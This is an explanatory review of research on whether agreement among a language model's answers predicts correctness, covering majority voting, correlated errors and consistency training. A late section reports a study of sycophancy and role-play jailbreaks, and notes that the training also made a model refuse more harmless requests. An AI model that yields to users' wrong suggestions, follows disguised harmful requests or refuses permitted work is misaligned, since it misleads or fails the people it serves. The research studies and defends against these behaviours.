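The best-known use of agreement is self-consistency, a method Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022. The model writes several chains of reasoning for one question, and the software returns the most common final answer. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), using 40 chains raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model, on GSM8K from 56.5 to 74.4 percent.

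The correct answer wins a vote among a model's answers if it is the most common one, even without a majority. If a model is right 30 percent of the time and gives seven wrong answers 10 percent of the time each, a large enough vote will almost always be right. If one wrong answer gets 40 percent instead, a large vote will almost always be wrong, although a single answer would still be right 30 percent of the time. Adding votes makes the model's most common answer more likely to win, whether or not it is correct.

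On hard questions, the most common answer is often wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models, Qwen and Llama, on difficult science problems. When Qwen's answers agreed most, the most common answer was right 52.5 percent of the time. For Llama it was right 28.6 percent of the time, less often than when its answers agreed least. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites results from GPQA Diamond, where voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6 percent of problems for one model and 65.7 percent for another.

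Those percentages are shares of problems and don't show how much the total score changed. Voting can lower a model's 10 percent chance of solving a problem by at most 10 points, but it can raise a 60 percent chance by up to 40 points, so a few large gains can outweigh many small losses.

Althoubi drew eight answers per problem from each of eight models and measured how much voting over the answers improved accuracy. On MATH-500, voting raised accuracy by 1.1 points for models that reason before answering and by 3.5 points for the others. The reasoning models made fewer errors to begin with, however, and voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups. On four other benchmarks, it removed about 16 percent of the errors for reasoning models and 9 percent for the others.

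Giving confident answers more weight did not help. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods with the eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations reliably beat a plain vote. The weights changed the winning answer on only 1.5 percent of problems, and when they did, the new answer was right only slightly more than half the time. By one measure of confidence, the answer's probability, more confident answers from the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 were more likely to be right when the model did not reason first, but more likely to be wrong when it did.

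### High agreement on hard questions

Many systems use agreement as a confidence score, for example to decide which answers a person should check. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested how well this works with data from 53 participants in a graduate computer science course. Participants sent each question to a model 50 times at temperature 1 without changing the prompt, so their scores measure repeat agreement.

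Together they collected 265,000 answers from GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions, mini and nano. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which offers four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The rank correlation between agreement and the correctness of the majority answer was positive in all 12 combinations of model, prompting method and benchmark, but it was only 0.20 to 0.59. It was generally higher on AIME, as we would expect if wrong answers scatter more when more are possible.

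GPT-4.1 had the lowest correlation on both benchmarks. On GPQA, its answers reached at least 80 percent agreement in 77 percent of entries, where an entry is one participant's 50 answers to one question. The majority answer was wrong in 48 percent of those high-agreement entries.

Ding's figures make it possible to work out how often right and wrong majority answers reach 80 percent agreement. For GPT-4.1, 0.77 × 0.52, or 40 percent, of all entries have both high agreement and a right answer. Since 48 percent of entries have a right answer, 83 percent of right answers reach high agreement. The last two columns of this table come from the same calculation:

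| Model on GPQA | Majority right | High agreement | Right, if agreement is high | Right answers with high agreement | Wrong answers with high agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% | 83% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, same questions | 52% | 62% | 64% | 76% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct answer | 52% | 59% | 61% | 69% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | 58% | 59% | 72% | 73% | 39% |

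GPT-4.1 is close to the second imaginary model above. Its likelihood ratio is 83/71, or about 1.2, so high agreement raises the chance that an answer is right from 48 to only 52 percent. For GPT-4.1 mini on the same questions, the ratio is about 1.6 and the chance rises from 52 to 64 percent.

The last two rows show the effect of chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step. GPT-4.1 mini reached high agreement just as often, but more of those answers were right. Accuracy for single answers rose by about 7 points on both benchmarks, and this gain is much more certain than any improvement in how well agreement predicts correctness. The correlation between agreement and correctness rose from 0.26 to 0.38 on GPQA, a borderline significant increase, and hardly changed on AIME.

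#### Reordering the options

Agreement on a letter may reflect an option's position as well as its content. To test this, Ding ran 48 GPQA questions with the options in their original order and in two random orders, collecting 50 answers to each question in each order. The majority answer was the same option text in all three orders for only 35 percent of the questions with GPT-4.1 mini, and for 56 percent with GPT-4.1. The majority answer across 50 identical prompts can therefore change when the options are reordered, even though their order should make no difference.

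Both models also chose D only about 15 percent of the time, although the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters. Accuracy fell after the reordering, from 50 to 29 percent for GPT-4.1 mini and from 46 to 39 percent for GPT-4.1. The low rate of choosing D doesn't explain that drop, because random reordering should leave the right answers spread about as evenly as before. With 48 questions, much of the drop could be due to chance.

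#### Claude models

Ding also asked three Claude models 48 GPQA questions ten times each. Opus 4.7, the largest, had the highest agreement. Its agreement was at least 80 percent on 88 percent of the questions, but 36 percent of those high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20 percent for the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was also slightly more accurate overall, at 63 percent against 58, a difference of about two questions. Ding could not control the temperature or stop the models from reasoning internally.

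Agreement between models from different companies was not a reliable sign of correctness either. GPT-4.1 and Sonnet missed 14 of the same questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, compared with about five expected by chance given how often each model chose each letter. GPT-4.1 and Opus chose the same wrong option on 6 of the 12 questions they both missed, which was not significantly above chance. All four models missed the same six questions, although a few GPQA questions may have mistakes in the answer key.

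#### How far to trust the course data

The participants wrote their own prompts, may have shared code, and did not record which version of a model they used or when. Answers that their programs could not read counted as wrong. Ding therefore reran 48 questions with one fixed prompt and recorded model versions. GPT-4.1 again had higher average agreement than GPT-4.1 mini, at 89 percent against 82 percent, and the majority answer was correct on 48 percent of the questions for both models. The correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.35 for GPT-4.1 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller gap than before and too small to be reliable in a sample of this size. The evidence that GPT-4.1 was more consistent without being more accurate is thus stronger than the evidence that its agreement was a worse guide to correctness.

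On 28 percent of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who asked, even though they wrote different prompts. This is limited evidence of how changing the prompt affects the answer, because each question had an average of only 2.5 participants per condition and "every participant" sometimes means one or two people.

Agreement was more useful for reducing the cost of sampling. A rule that stopped sampling once the answers had clearly converged needed an average of 19.8 answers instead of 50, with the same error rate. If the first dozen answers are identical, the next 38 will rarely change the most common answer, whether or not it is correct.

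### Errors that repeated sampling misses

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied self-consistent errors, which are wrong answers that a model repeats with the same meaning in every sample. They compared each model's greedy answer with 15 samples drawn at temperature 0.5 and counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers matched under two-way entailment.

The number of errors that qualify depends heavily on these settings. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" with probability 0.8 and "Canberra" with probability 0.2 at temperature 1. The chance that 15 samples all name Sydney is 0.8¹⁵, or 3.5 percent. At temperature 0.5, the probability of Sydney rises to 0.94, and the chance of 15 matching errors to about 40 percent.

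Tan and colleagues tested Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller ones did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of all errors as model size increased.

A larger model's unanimous answers can be more reliable than a smaller model's even if a larger share of its errors is unanimous. Suppose a small model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, 480 of them unanimously, and 400 wrong, 100 of them unanimously. A larger model gets 800 right, 720 of them unanimously, and 200 wrong, 100 of them unanimously. The unanimous share of errors is 25 percent for the small model and 50 percent for the larger one, but a unanimous answer is right 83 percent of the time for the small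 model and 88 percent for the larger one.

#### Why the detectors did badly

Tan and colleagues then tested several error detectors, including semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers vary in meaning. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 for self-consistent errors, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, and 0.88 for other errors.

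Part of this result follows from how Tan and colleagues sorted the errors. They selected errors whose samples all agreed, so each has a semantic entropy of zero, the lowest possible value. A wrong answer in this group can therefore at best tie with a right one, and AUROC counts a tie as half. If 90 percent of right answers also have zero entropy, the AUROC is 0.45. The sorting also raises the 0.88, because every error in that group had at least one sample that disagreed.

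Ordinary use includes both self-consistent and inconsistent errors. If the two kinds were equally common, a detector's overall AUROC would be about 0.67, the average of the results for each kind.

Self-consistent errors are also harder to spot even with detectors that don't count agreement. Asking Llama whether its own answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.63 for self-consistent errors and 0.76 for other errors. A small classifier trained on the model's internal activity did better, with AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.92.

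A second model can help detect self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues had another model process the same answer and trained a second classifier on that model's internal activity. Combining the two classifiers raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. This works because different models often make different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions on which Qwen 2.5 14B made a self-consistent error.

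That figure doesn't necessarily conflict with Ding's 10 out of 14 shared wrong answers, because the two count different things. Ding counted only questions that both models missed, and each question had just three wrong options. The 9.6 percent is a share of all of Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that Llama got right, and the answers were free text.

#### Reasoning models

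Neither study covers models trained to reason before they answer, except for Ding's small test of Claude. Althoubi fills some of this gap with Qwen3, which can run with reasoning turned on or off while everything else about the model stays the same. The test takes two wrong answers to the same problem at random and checks whether they match:

| Model and benchmark | Matching wrong answers, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
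|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, GPQA Diamond | 65% | 77% |
| Qwen3 32B, GPQA Diamond | 61% | 74% |
| Qwen3 8B, MATH-500 | 38% | 51% |
| Qwen3 32B, MATH-500 | 30% | 49% |

Reasoning raised the figure in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks. Since reasoning also leaves fewer and perhaps harder problems unsolved, Althoubi repeated the test on problems that the model had missed at least twice both with and without reasoning. Reasoning still raised the figure in all nine comparisons that had enough such problems.

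When a reasoning model is wrong, its answers are more likely to agree, but it is also wrong less often. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37 to 14 percent with reasoning. Reasoning therefore improves the prior odds of a correct answer but makes unanimity more common among wrong answers, so a unanimous answer could be either more or less likely to be right.

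### Agreement across different prompts

Repeated sampling can miss an error that depends on one particular wording, so agreement across paraphrases might be expected to predict correctness better. Wu and colleagues compared the two for 16 models and found that it did slightly worse. The table shows the average AUROC for each, along with their own score, which measures how far the answers shift after a neutral sentence:

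| Benchmark | Repeat agreement | Agreement across paraphrases | Shift after a neutral sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| FActScore (long factual texts) | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
| HumanEval (code) | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| MMLU (high school statistics) | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |

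This may be because faulty paraphrases add disagreement of their own, whereas a neutral sentence leaves the question unchanged. How well the scores predict a correct answer depends far more on the benchmark than on the method. All three are useful for arithmetic but only a little better than guessing for high school statistics.

#### Persistent and random errors

Ganesh and colleagues measured agreement across prompts using one answer per prompt. They counted a question as consistent if the answers to two randomly chosen prompts matched at least 80 percent of the time. This divides questions into consistently right, consistently wrong and inconsistent. They label the inconsistent questions "randomness", including those the model answers correctly on the benchmark's standard prompt.

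Consistent and inconsistent errors do different harm. In one example, a pregnant patient may have Lyme disease. Llama 3 8B Instruct chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy, regardless of the order of the options. The version without instruction training changed its answer when the order changed. A doctor who asked twice might notice the changing answer but not the consistent error.

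Most errors on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, were persistent. For example, Llama 3 8B Instruct kept choosing Rosa Parks when asked who first refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger during the civil rights movement. The correct answer was Claudette Colvin, who refused nine months before Parks. Errors on the medical benchmark Med-HALT were much more often random.

Two models can have the same accuracy but differ widely in how consistently they answer. On Med-HALT, Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct were both right about 35 percent of the time. Across 20 orderings of the answer options, Llama 2 changed its answer at least once on 61 percent of the questions, and Llama 3 did so on 31 percent.

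These figures imply that when Llama 3 8B Instruct gave the same answer in all 20 orders, that answer was right at most about half the time. The model gave the same answer in every order on 69 percent of the questions. Its average accuracy was 34.6 percent, so it can't have been right in every order on more than 34.6 percent of them. It must therefore have been wrong in every order on at least 34.4 percent.

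#### Whether detectors find errors or inconsistency

Ganesh and colleagues conclude that common error detectors detect consistency rather than correctness. They tested four detectors on three benchmarks, using 16 models released between 2021 and 2024. For each model, they calculated each detector's average score for right and wrong answers, then tested whether the gap was reliable across models. They did the same for consistent and inconsistent answers.

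The detectors' scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of the 12 tests, and between right and wrong answers in 6. The detectors therefore tracked correctness some of the time, and the conclusion is too strong as stated. On TruthfulQA, where most errors are persistent, none of the four detectors' scores differed significantly between right and wrong answers, while three of the four did on each of the other two benchmarks. This fits the Bayes example, in which agreement predicts correctness less well as wrong answers become more unanimous. The tests compare averages, so they don't show how well a detector would sort individual answers.

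Giving a model documents to consult can turn persistent errors into random ones. When Ganesh and colleagues added a Wikipedia search, more answers became consistently right, but many of the remaining errors varied with the question's wording because different paraphrases retrieved different documents. People who use disagreement as a warning may prefer this, since random errors are easier to notice.

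#### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

A model that consistently answers a question correctly under one prompt can be confidently wrong under another. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) first found questions that a model answered correctly all six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling. They then put each question in a new setting, such as a message from a child asking for help with a school project, and examined cases where the greedy answer became wrong.

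Between 10 and 40 percent of these errors had high certainty, meaning that their certainty scores were above the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers. The result held for three measures of certainty, including semantic entropy. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with a wider set of tests, reports a similar range of 9 to 43 percent.

Repeating either prompt would be misleading in such a case, because the first produces a stable correct answer and the second may produce an equally stable wrong one. Comparing answers across the two prompts reveals the conflict, which is a good reason to vary the prompt even though paraphrases did slightly worse on average in Wu and colleagues' comparison.

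A model can still make the same error under two unusual prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, 27 percent of the high-certainty errors that occurred in at least one of two settings occurred in both, compared with about 4 percent for randomly chosen errors. The second setting is a less convincing test because the model has to answer as Bob, the weaker of two students, who only needs to pass an exam. Some of its wrong answers may therefore come from playing the role well.

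### Whether more consistent models are more competent

Agreement may help to identify better models even if it is a poor guide to whether a single answer is correct. This would be especially useful in fields such as philosophy, where questions often have no agreed answer. Oesterheld tested the idea with the reworded critiques described earlier. For each of 32 models, he compared the inconsistency of its scores with how often it ranked pairs of critiques in the wrong order.

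More inconsistent models tended to make more ranking errors, but the correlation was only 0.38, so differences in consistency account for about 14 percent of the differences in ranking errors. That figure excludes Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, which was about ten times as inconsistent as the next worst model. Including it lowers the correlation to 0.19, which is not significant. A rank correlation, which ignores how extreme the outlier is, barely changes, from 0.36 to 0.35. The weak relationship is therefore probably real, but it has clear exceptions, such as GPT-4.1 Nano, a small and fairly weak model that was among the most consistent.

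Comparing models doesn't show whether making one model more consistent would make it more competent, because larger models may be better at both. Oesterheld therefore also gave single models many randomly assembled prompts. Across 116 prompts for GPT-5 Nano, those that produced more consistent scores tended to produce better rankings, with a correlation of 0.24. Across 105 prompts for the older Claude Haiku 3, the correlation was 0.03. Both measurements were noisy for each prompt, which tends to weaken a correlation, so more samples might show a stronger relationship.

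*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, by Mancoridis and Hitzig, reports the opposite relationship in medicine. It measures a third kind of consistency, which is whether a model's judgment of its own output matches the instruction that produced it. For example, a model is told to produce a valid example of a medical concept and later judges whether its example is valid. This measure doesn't use repeated or paraphrased prompts.

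Mancoridis and Hitzig compared this score with how often ten models repeated mistakes from a list that doctors had checked. Models with higher consistency repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy on medical exam questions. At the same exam accuracy, a consistency score 0.2 higher was associated with about 25 percent higher odds of repeating a listed mistake.

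This pattern appears only between models. Within one model, greater consistency on a concept such as triage did not predict more mistakes on that concept. The comparison therefore rests on ten models, which differ in many other ways. The result also depends on which mistakes were listed, because a model would repeat more of them if the list included its own errors.

The relationship was also substantially weaker without one of the twelve consistency tests, in which a model gives a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then evaluates it. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their score doesn't fully separate consistency from a tendency to say "yes". A model that approves whatever it reads will approve its own earlier work, and may also approve medical advice that leaves out a warning.

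## Why wrong answers agree, and what training for agreement does

In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet showed that if jurors err independently and each is right with the same probability above one half, the chance of a correct majority approaches 1 as the jury grows. With 51 jurors who are each 60 percent likely to be right, the majority is right about 93 percent of the time, but this falls to about 7 percent if each juror is only 40 percent likely to be right.

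The result depends on the answers being independent. Suppose a model always gets the same 60 percent of questions right and the other 40 percent wrong. A single answer to a random question is still 60 percent likely to be right, but all 51 answers to that question are right or wrong together, so voting leaves accuracy at 60 percent.

The effective number of votes measures this loss. If every pair of votes has correlation ρ, the average of n votes is as noisy as the average of this many independent ones:

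n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Fifty votes with a correlation of 0.5 carry about as much information as two independent votes (50/25.5 ≈ 1.96). More votes would hardly help, because the effective number of independent votes can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 1/0.5 = 2 here.

Repeated answers to one prompt are separate random draws, so their correlation comes from differences between questions. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of answering correctly on half of a set of yes/no questions and a 30 percent chance on the other half. Its average accuracy is 60 percent and the correlation ρ is 0.375, so 51 votes are equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. A majority vote over 51 answers gets nearly all of the first half right and nearly all of the second half wrong, which lowers accuracy to about 50 percent.

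### Possible causes of shared errors

Researchers have proposed several reasons why wrong answers agree:

- The training data repeats a misconception.
- One wrong option is especially attractive.
- The model favors a letter or a position in the list of options.
- Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, concentrates probability on one answer.

Option position is the most directly tested of these explanations. When Ding reordered the options, the majority answer often changed. The closest test of the post-training explanation comes from Althoubi, who found that wrong answers matched more often when Qwen3 reasoned before answering. But turning reasoning on in a finished model doesn't isolate the effect of post-training.

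The role of training data remains mostly conjecture. Tan and colleagues suggest that self-consistent errors may come from common misconceptions in the data or from biases in supervised training, but they tested neither idea. A direct test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their data contains a particular misconception.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made similar forecasting errors because of shared data, similar post-training and similar architecture, but it didn't test these explanations. On 568 yes/no questions about events, the correlations between the models' errors were 0.74 to 0.82. These correlations overstate how much the models share mistakes. For example, two forecasters who correctly give every toss of a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads have perfectly correlated errors, because both are 0.5 too low after heads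 and 0.5 too high after tails.

### A stable preference for one wrong answer

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, estimated how much agreement an attractive wrong answer can explain. They reanalyzed Ding's data in batches, each containing one participant's 50 answers to one question. They kept the batches whose most common answer was wrong and measured what share of the votes that answer received. Then they simulated batches under three null models, which are sets of simplifying assumptions:

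1. The model has the same accuracy on each question as in the data, and its wrong votes spread evenly over the wrong answers.
2. The model also has a stable preference among the wrong answers to each question. The simulation estimates the accuracy and this preference from other batches on the same question, so no batch predicts itself.
3. The preference can vary from batch to batch.

In the first two simulations, the votes within a batch are independent. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, the winning wrong answer received about 86 percent of the votes in the real batches. The published figures imply about 38 percent in the first simulation and 79 percent in the second. Zhang and colleagues call the ratio of the second simulation to the real data the mechanical coverage, which is 92 percent here. The table shows it for each model:

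| Model | Batches per question | GPQA | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.5 | 92% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.7 | 81% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | 2.4 | 93% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 2.5 | 90% | 78% |
| Five open-weight models | 4 | 100–101% | 101–106% |

Every vote has a top answer, so even the first simulation reproduces 34 to 55 percent of the agreement. A coverage of 59 percent therefore does not mean that a stable preference caused 59 percent of the errors.

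Coverage is probably lower on AIME because its answers are open-ended and Ding's participants wrote their own prompts. GPQA has only three wrong options per question, so different prompts often lead to the same one. On AIME, different prompts can lead to different wrong numbers. Suppose three participants' batches each give 90 percent of their votes to a different wrong answer, 112, 208 and 415. To simulate the first batch, the method pools the other two, where the votes are split mostly between 208 and 415. The top answer in the simulated batch then gets about half the votes instead of 90 percent.

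The third simulation, in which preferences vary between batches, supports this explanation. It produced 1.4 to 2.1 times the agreement observed on AIME, so such variation is more than enough to explain the gap. The result for GPT-4.1 mini without step-by-step prompting is also consistent with it. That setup had by far the most batches per question, and so the most prompts to pool, and it had the lowest coverage on both benchmarks.

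Zhang and colleagues collected the open-weight data themselves, using one fixed prompt and four batches of 32 answers per question. The small excess over 100 percent matches a bias they measured, which comes from estimating preferences from only three other batches. Low accuracy doesn't explain the contrast with GPT-4.1, because Qwen3.5-122B got 22 percent of its AIME answers right, within the range of the GPT-4.1 models, and still had a coverage of 104 percent.

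As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the two groups differ in both model and sampling protocol, so the data can't show which is responsible. The protocol seems more likely. Separate answers to a fixed prompt are independent draws from one distribution, as the second simulation assumes, so coverage should be close to 100 percent for any model. Running GPT-4.1 with one fixed prompt would test this, but it wouldn't explain why a model prefers a particular wrong answer.

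### Whether a second model helps

A second model is most useful when it makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both missed a question. On HELM, a leaderboard with four options per question, pairs drawn from 71 models did so 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random wrong answers. On a Hugging Face leaderboard where most questions have ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models averaged 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random wrong answers.

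Models from the same company or with the same architecture matched more often, by 2 to 8 percentage points. More accurate models also matched more often. According to the statistical model fitted to HELM, two models from different companies that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average choose the same wrong option about 74 percent of the time when both are wrong. Accurate models may avoid the obviously bad options and miss only questions with a convincing wrong option.

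Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, that all 37 tested models got wrong. The share of models choosing the most popular wrong option on each question ranged from about 23 percent, roughly what chance would produce, to 100 percent. The key should be checked for questions where every model chose the same "wrong" answer.

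Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none, partly because some firms drew the same model. That is roughly the share expected with only five or six independent firms.

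#### Pooling votes from several models

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pooled 25 answers from each of five open models. They tried five ways of combining the votes, including weighting by confidence, on four sets of yes/no or true/false questions. No method consistently beat a single answer. On 100 questions about events after the models' training data ended, every method performed at chance.

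Voting within a single model had mixed results too. It raised GPT-oss-20B's accuracy from 74.0 to 79.9 percent on factual questions but lowered Qwen3-32B's from 28.2 to 25.1 percent on questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Each set had only 35 to 100 questions, and the 95 percent interval for the 79.9 percent figure runs from 72 to 88. The results are evidence against a large, general benefit, but a gain of a few points could easily go undetected.

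The questions from Humanity's Last Exam are also unusual because the exam's makers screened out those that leading models could answer, which favors questions that models get wrong in the same way. Accuracy was as low as 5.7 percent (2 of 35), when guessing would score 50 percent.

To check whether models agree only because they know the same facts, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues wrote 10,000 prompts that contained 32 random characters and asked for a choice of A, B, C or D. No answer was correct, yet kappa was as high as 0.35 for some pairs of models. Kappa corrects for agreement that arises because both models choose one letter more often, so something in the strings must have influenced both models similarly. For example, both might tend to choose C when the string contains a C.

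The control shows that models can agree without shared factual knowledge. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the agreement to similar built-in tendencies and architectures, but similar training data could also make two models answer alike.

#### Why one study found only 9.6 percent overlap

Tan and colleagues' figure of 9.6 percent looks much more encouraging than the others but, as in the earlier comparison with Ding's results, the studies count different things:

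| Study | Questions counted | What counts as a match |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Both models are wrong | The same wrong option, with one answer from each |
| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues | Several models are wrong on a MATH problem | The same wrong answer (53%) |
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 14B repeats one error in every sample | Llama 3.1 70B repeats the same error in every sample |

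Only Tan and colleagues include questions that the second model gets right when measuring overlap. In an invented example, Qwen makes 100 self-consistent errors, and Llama misses 40 of those questions. Llama gives the same wrong answer as Qwen to 24 of the 40, and repeats it in every sample for 40 percent of those 24, or about 10 questions. The overlap is then 9.6 percent, even though the models give the same wrong answer to 60 percent of the questions they both miss.

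A second model can therefore help even if the two often give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Suppose two models are each right on 70 percent of four-option questions. If their errors are independent and they choose wrong options at random, an answer they agree on is right 94 percent of the time (0.49/0.52). If instead both models miss the same 20 percent of questions and give the same wrong answer on 60 percent of those, an answer they agree on is right 83 percent of the time (0.60/0.72), still much better than the 70 percent for either model alone.

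It also helps if the second model is stronger. Tan and colleagues used other models to help detect self-consistent errors by Qwen 2.5 7B on science questions. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845, and adding Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879. The classifier using the 70B model alone reached 0.874, so most of the gain came from using a stronger model rather than from combining two.

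### Training on the majority answer

Developers can also train a model to agree with itself. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) put each question into 4 to 15 prompt templates and treated the answer the model gave under more than half of them as correct. Training then made that answer more probable under every template. It also pulled the model's less confident predictions toward the most confident ones in the majority. The method skipped questions without a majority answer.

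Suppose a model gives the right answer on seven of ten prompt templates. Training for agreement makes it give that answer on the other three too, so agreement and accuracy both rise. If the model instead gives the same wrong answer on seven templates and the right answer on three, training replaces the right answers with the wrong one, so agreement rises while accuracy falls.

Hejabi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on 11 language datasets. On average, pairwise agreement rose by 11.6 points and F1, a measure of classification accuracy, by 8.9 points. The averages hide large differences:

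| Dataset | Agreement | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 50.9 → 77.0 | 35.4 → 70.3 |
| StoryCloze | 85.2 → 97.3 | 85.4 → 96.3 |
| ANLI R3 | 52.8 → 68.7 | 31.0 → 35.8 |
| CB | 46.7 → 50.3 | 31.7 → 31.8 |
| WSC | 74.3 → 75.2 | 42.4 → 41.7 |
| WiC | 85.0 → 87.0 | 11.5 → 10.0 |

Training the model toward the majority answer across prompts worked well on HellaSwag and StoryCloze, where the task is to choose how a passage continues. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the model had high agreement and a very low F1 before this training. It may have given nearly every question the same label, in which case training toward the majority answer could help little.

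A model trained on one dataset often improved on others, with a higher F1 in 74 of 80 combinations. However, Hejabi and colleagues didn't train on CB, WSC or WiC in this test because the method had worked poorly on them. They also used labelled validation questions to select the final models, so the procedure depended on correct answers even though the training did not.

#### More consistent but less accurate

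Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, trained models to restate a question, paraphrase it and check that the same option still fits. The test questions have three wordings each. For each question, Choi calculates the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across the wordings, then averages these over all questions and takes −log₂ of the result. A higher score means more consistency:

| Model and subject | Accuracy | Consistency score |
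|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 78.1 → 79.8% | 2.19 → 2.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 73.8 → 68.5% | 1.92 → 2.32 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 34.4 → 40.5% | 2.73 → 2.62 |
| Qwen3 4B, mathematics | 94.2 → 95.1% | 4.49 → 4.86 |

In mathematics, Llama became more consistent, with its average standard deviation falling from about 0.26 to 0.20, but it lost 5.3 points of accuracy. Mistral became more accurate and slightly less consistent. A model that always fails a question has a standard deviation of zero on it, so measured consistency can improve when a model stops giving occasional right answers.

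Llama's gains in consistency may also come partly from how Choi chose the questions. The benchmark contains only questions on which the original Llama 3.1 8B did well with some wordings but not others. Almost any change to that model could make it look more consistent on questions selected for its inconsistency. This problem doesn't affect the results for Mistral and Qwen, and Mistral's were mixed.

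### Training models to ignore a user's opinion

Consistency training can use a more reliable target than a majority vote when the developer knows which prompt is likely to produce a good answer. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied this to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. They recorded a model's answer to a plain question, then trained it to give the same answer when the user suggests a wrong one, for example by saying "I like answer A, but what do you think?"

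The table shows how often models avoided the user's wrong suggestion and how accurately they answered the plain questions in MMLU:

| Model | Avoided the suggestion | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 → 74.0% | 65.9 → 66.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 → 80.0% | 76.9 → 78.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 → 89.2% | 90.3 → 89.1% |

It mattered that the model was trained on its own fresh answers. Training Gemini on old answers from GPT-3.5 cut its accuracy to 66.4 percent and made it more sycophantic. But the model's own answer can be wrong, and training then teaches it to keep the error. The users in this test always suggested wrong answers, so the results don't show whether the trained models would still accept a good correction.

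Irpan and colleagues also used the method against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as role-play. They warn that the method could make a model consistently unsafe, so they kept only requests that the model refused when they were stated plainly. On one test of Gemini, the success rate of jailbreaks fell from 67.8 to 2.9 percent.

The training also made Gemini less likely to answer contrast prompts, which are harmless requests that look like jailbreaks. The share it answered fell from 98.1 to 73.1 percent. The training pairs taught the model when to respond alike but included no examples of when to respond differently. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples would help.

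### Rewarding the most popular answer

Test-time reinforcement learning repeats the majority vote throughout training, using the updated model each time. The model answers each problem many times, the software treats the most common answer as correct, and training rewards every response that matches it.

Training for agreement can amplify small differences. Suppose a problem has two possible answers and each round of training doubles the odds of the more popular one. After three rounds, a right answer that started with 55 percent of the votes has 91 percent, while one that started with 45 percent has 9 percent. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same feedback loop and reports that false majorities become much more common as problems get harder.

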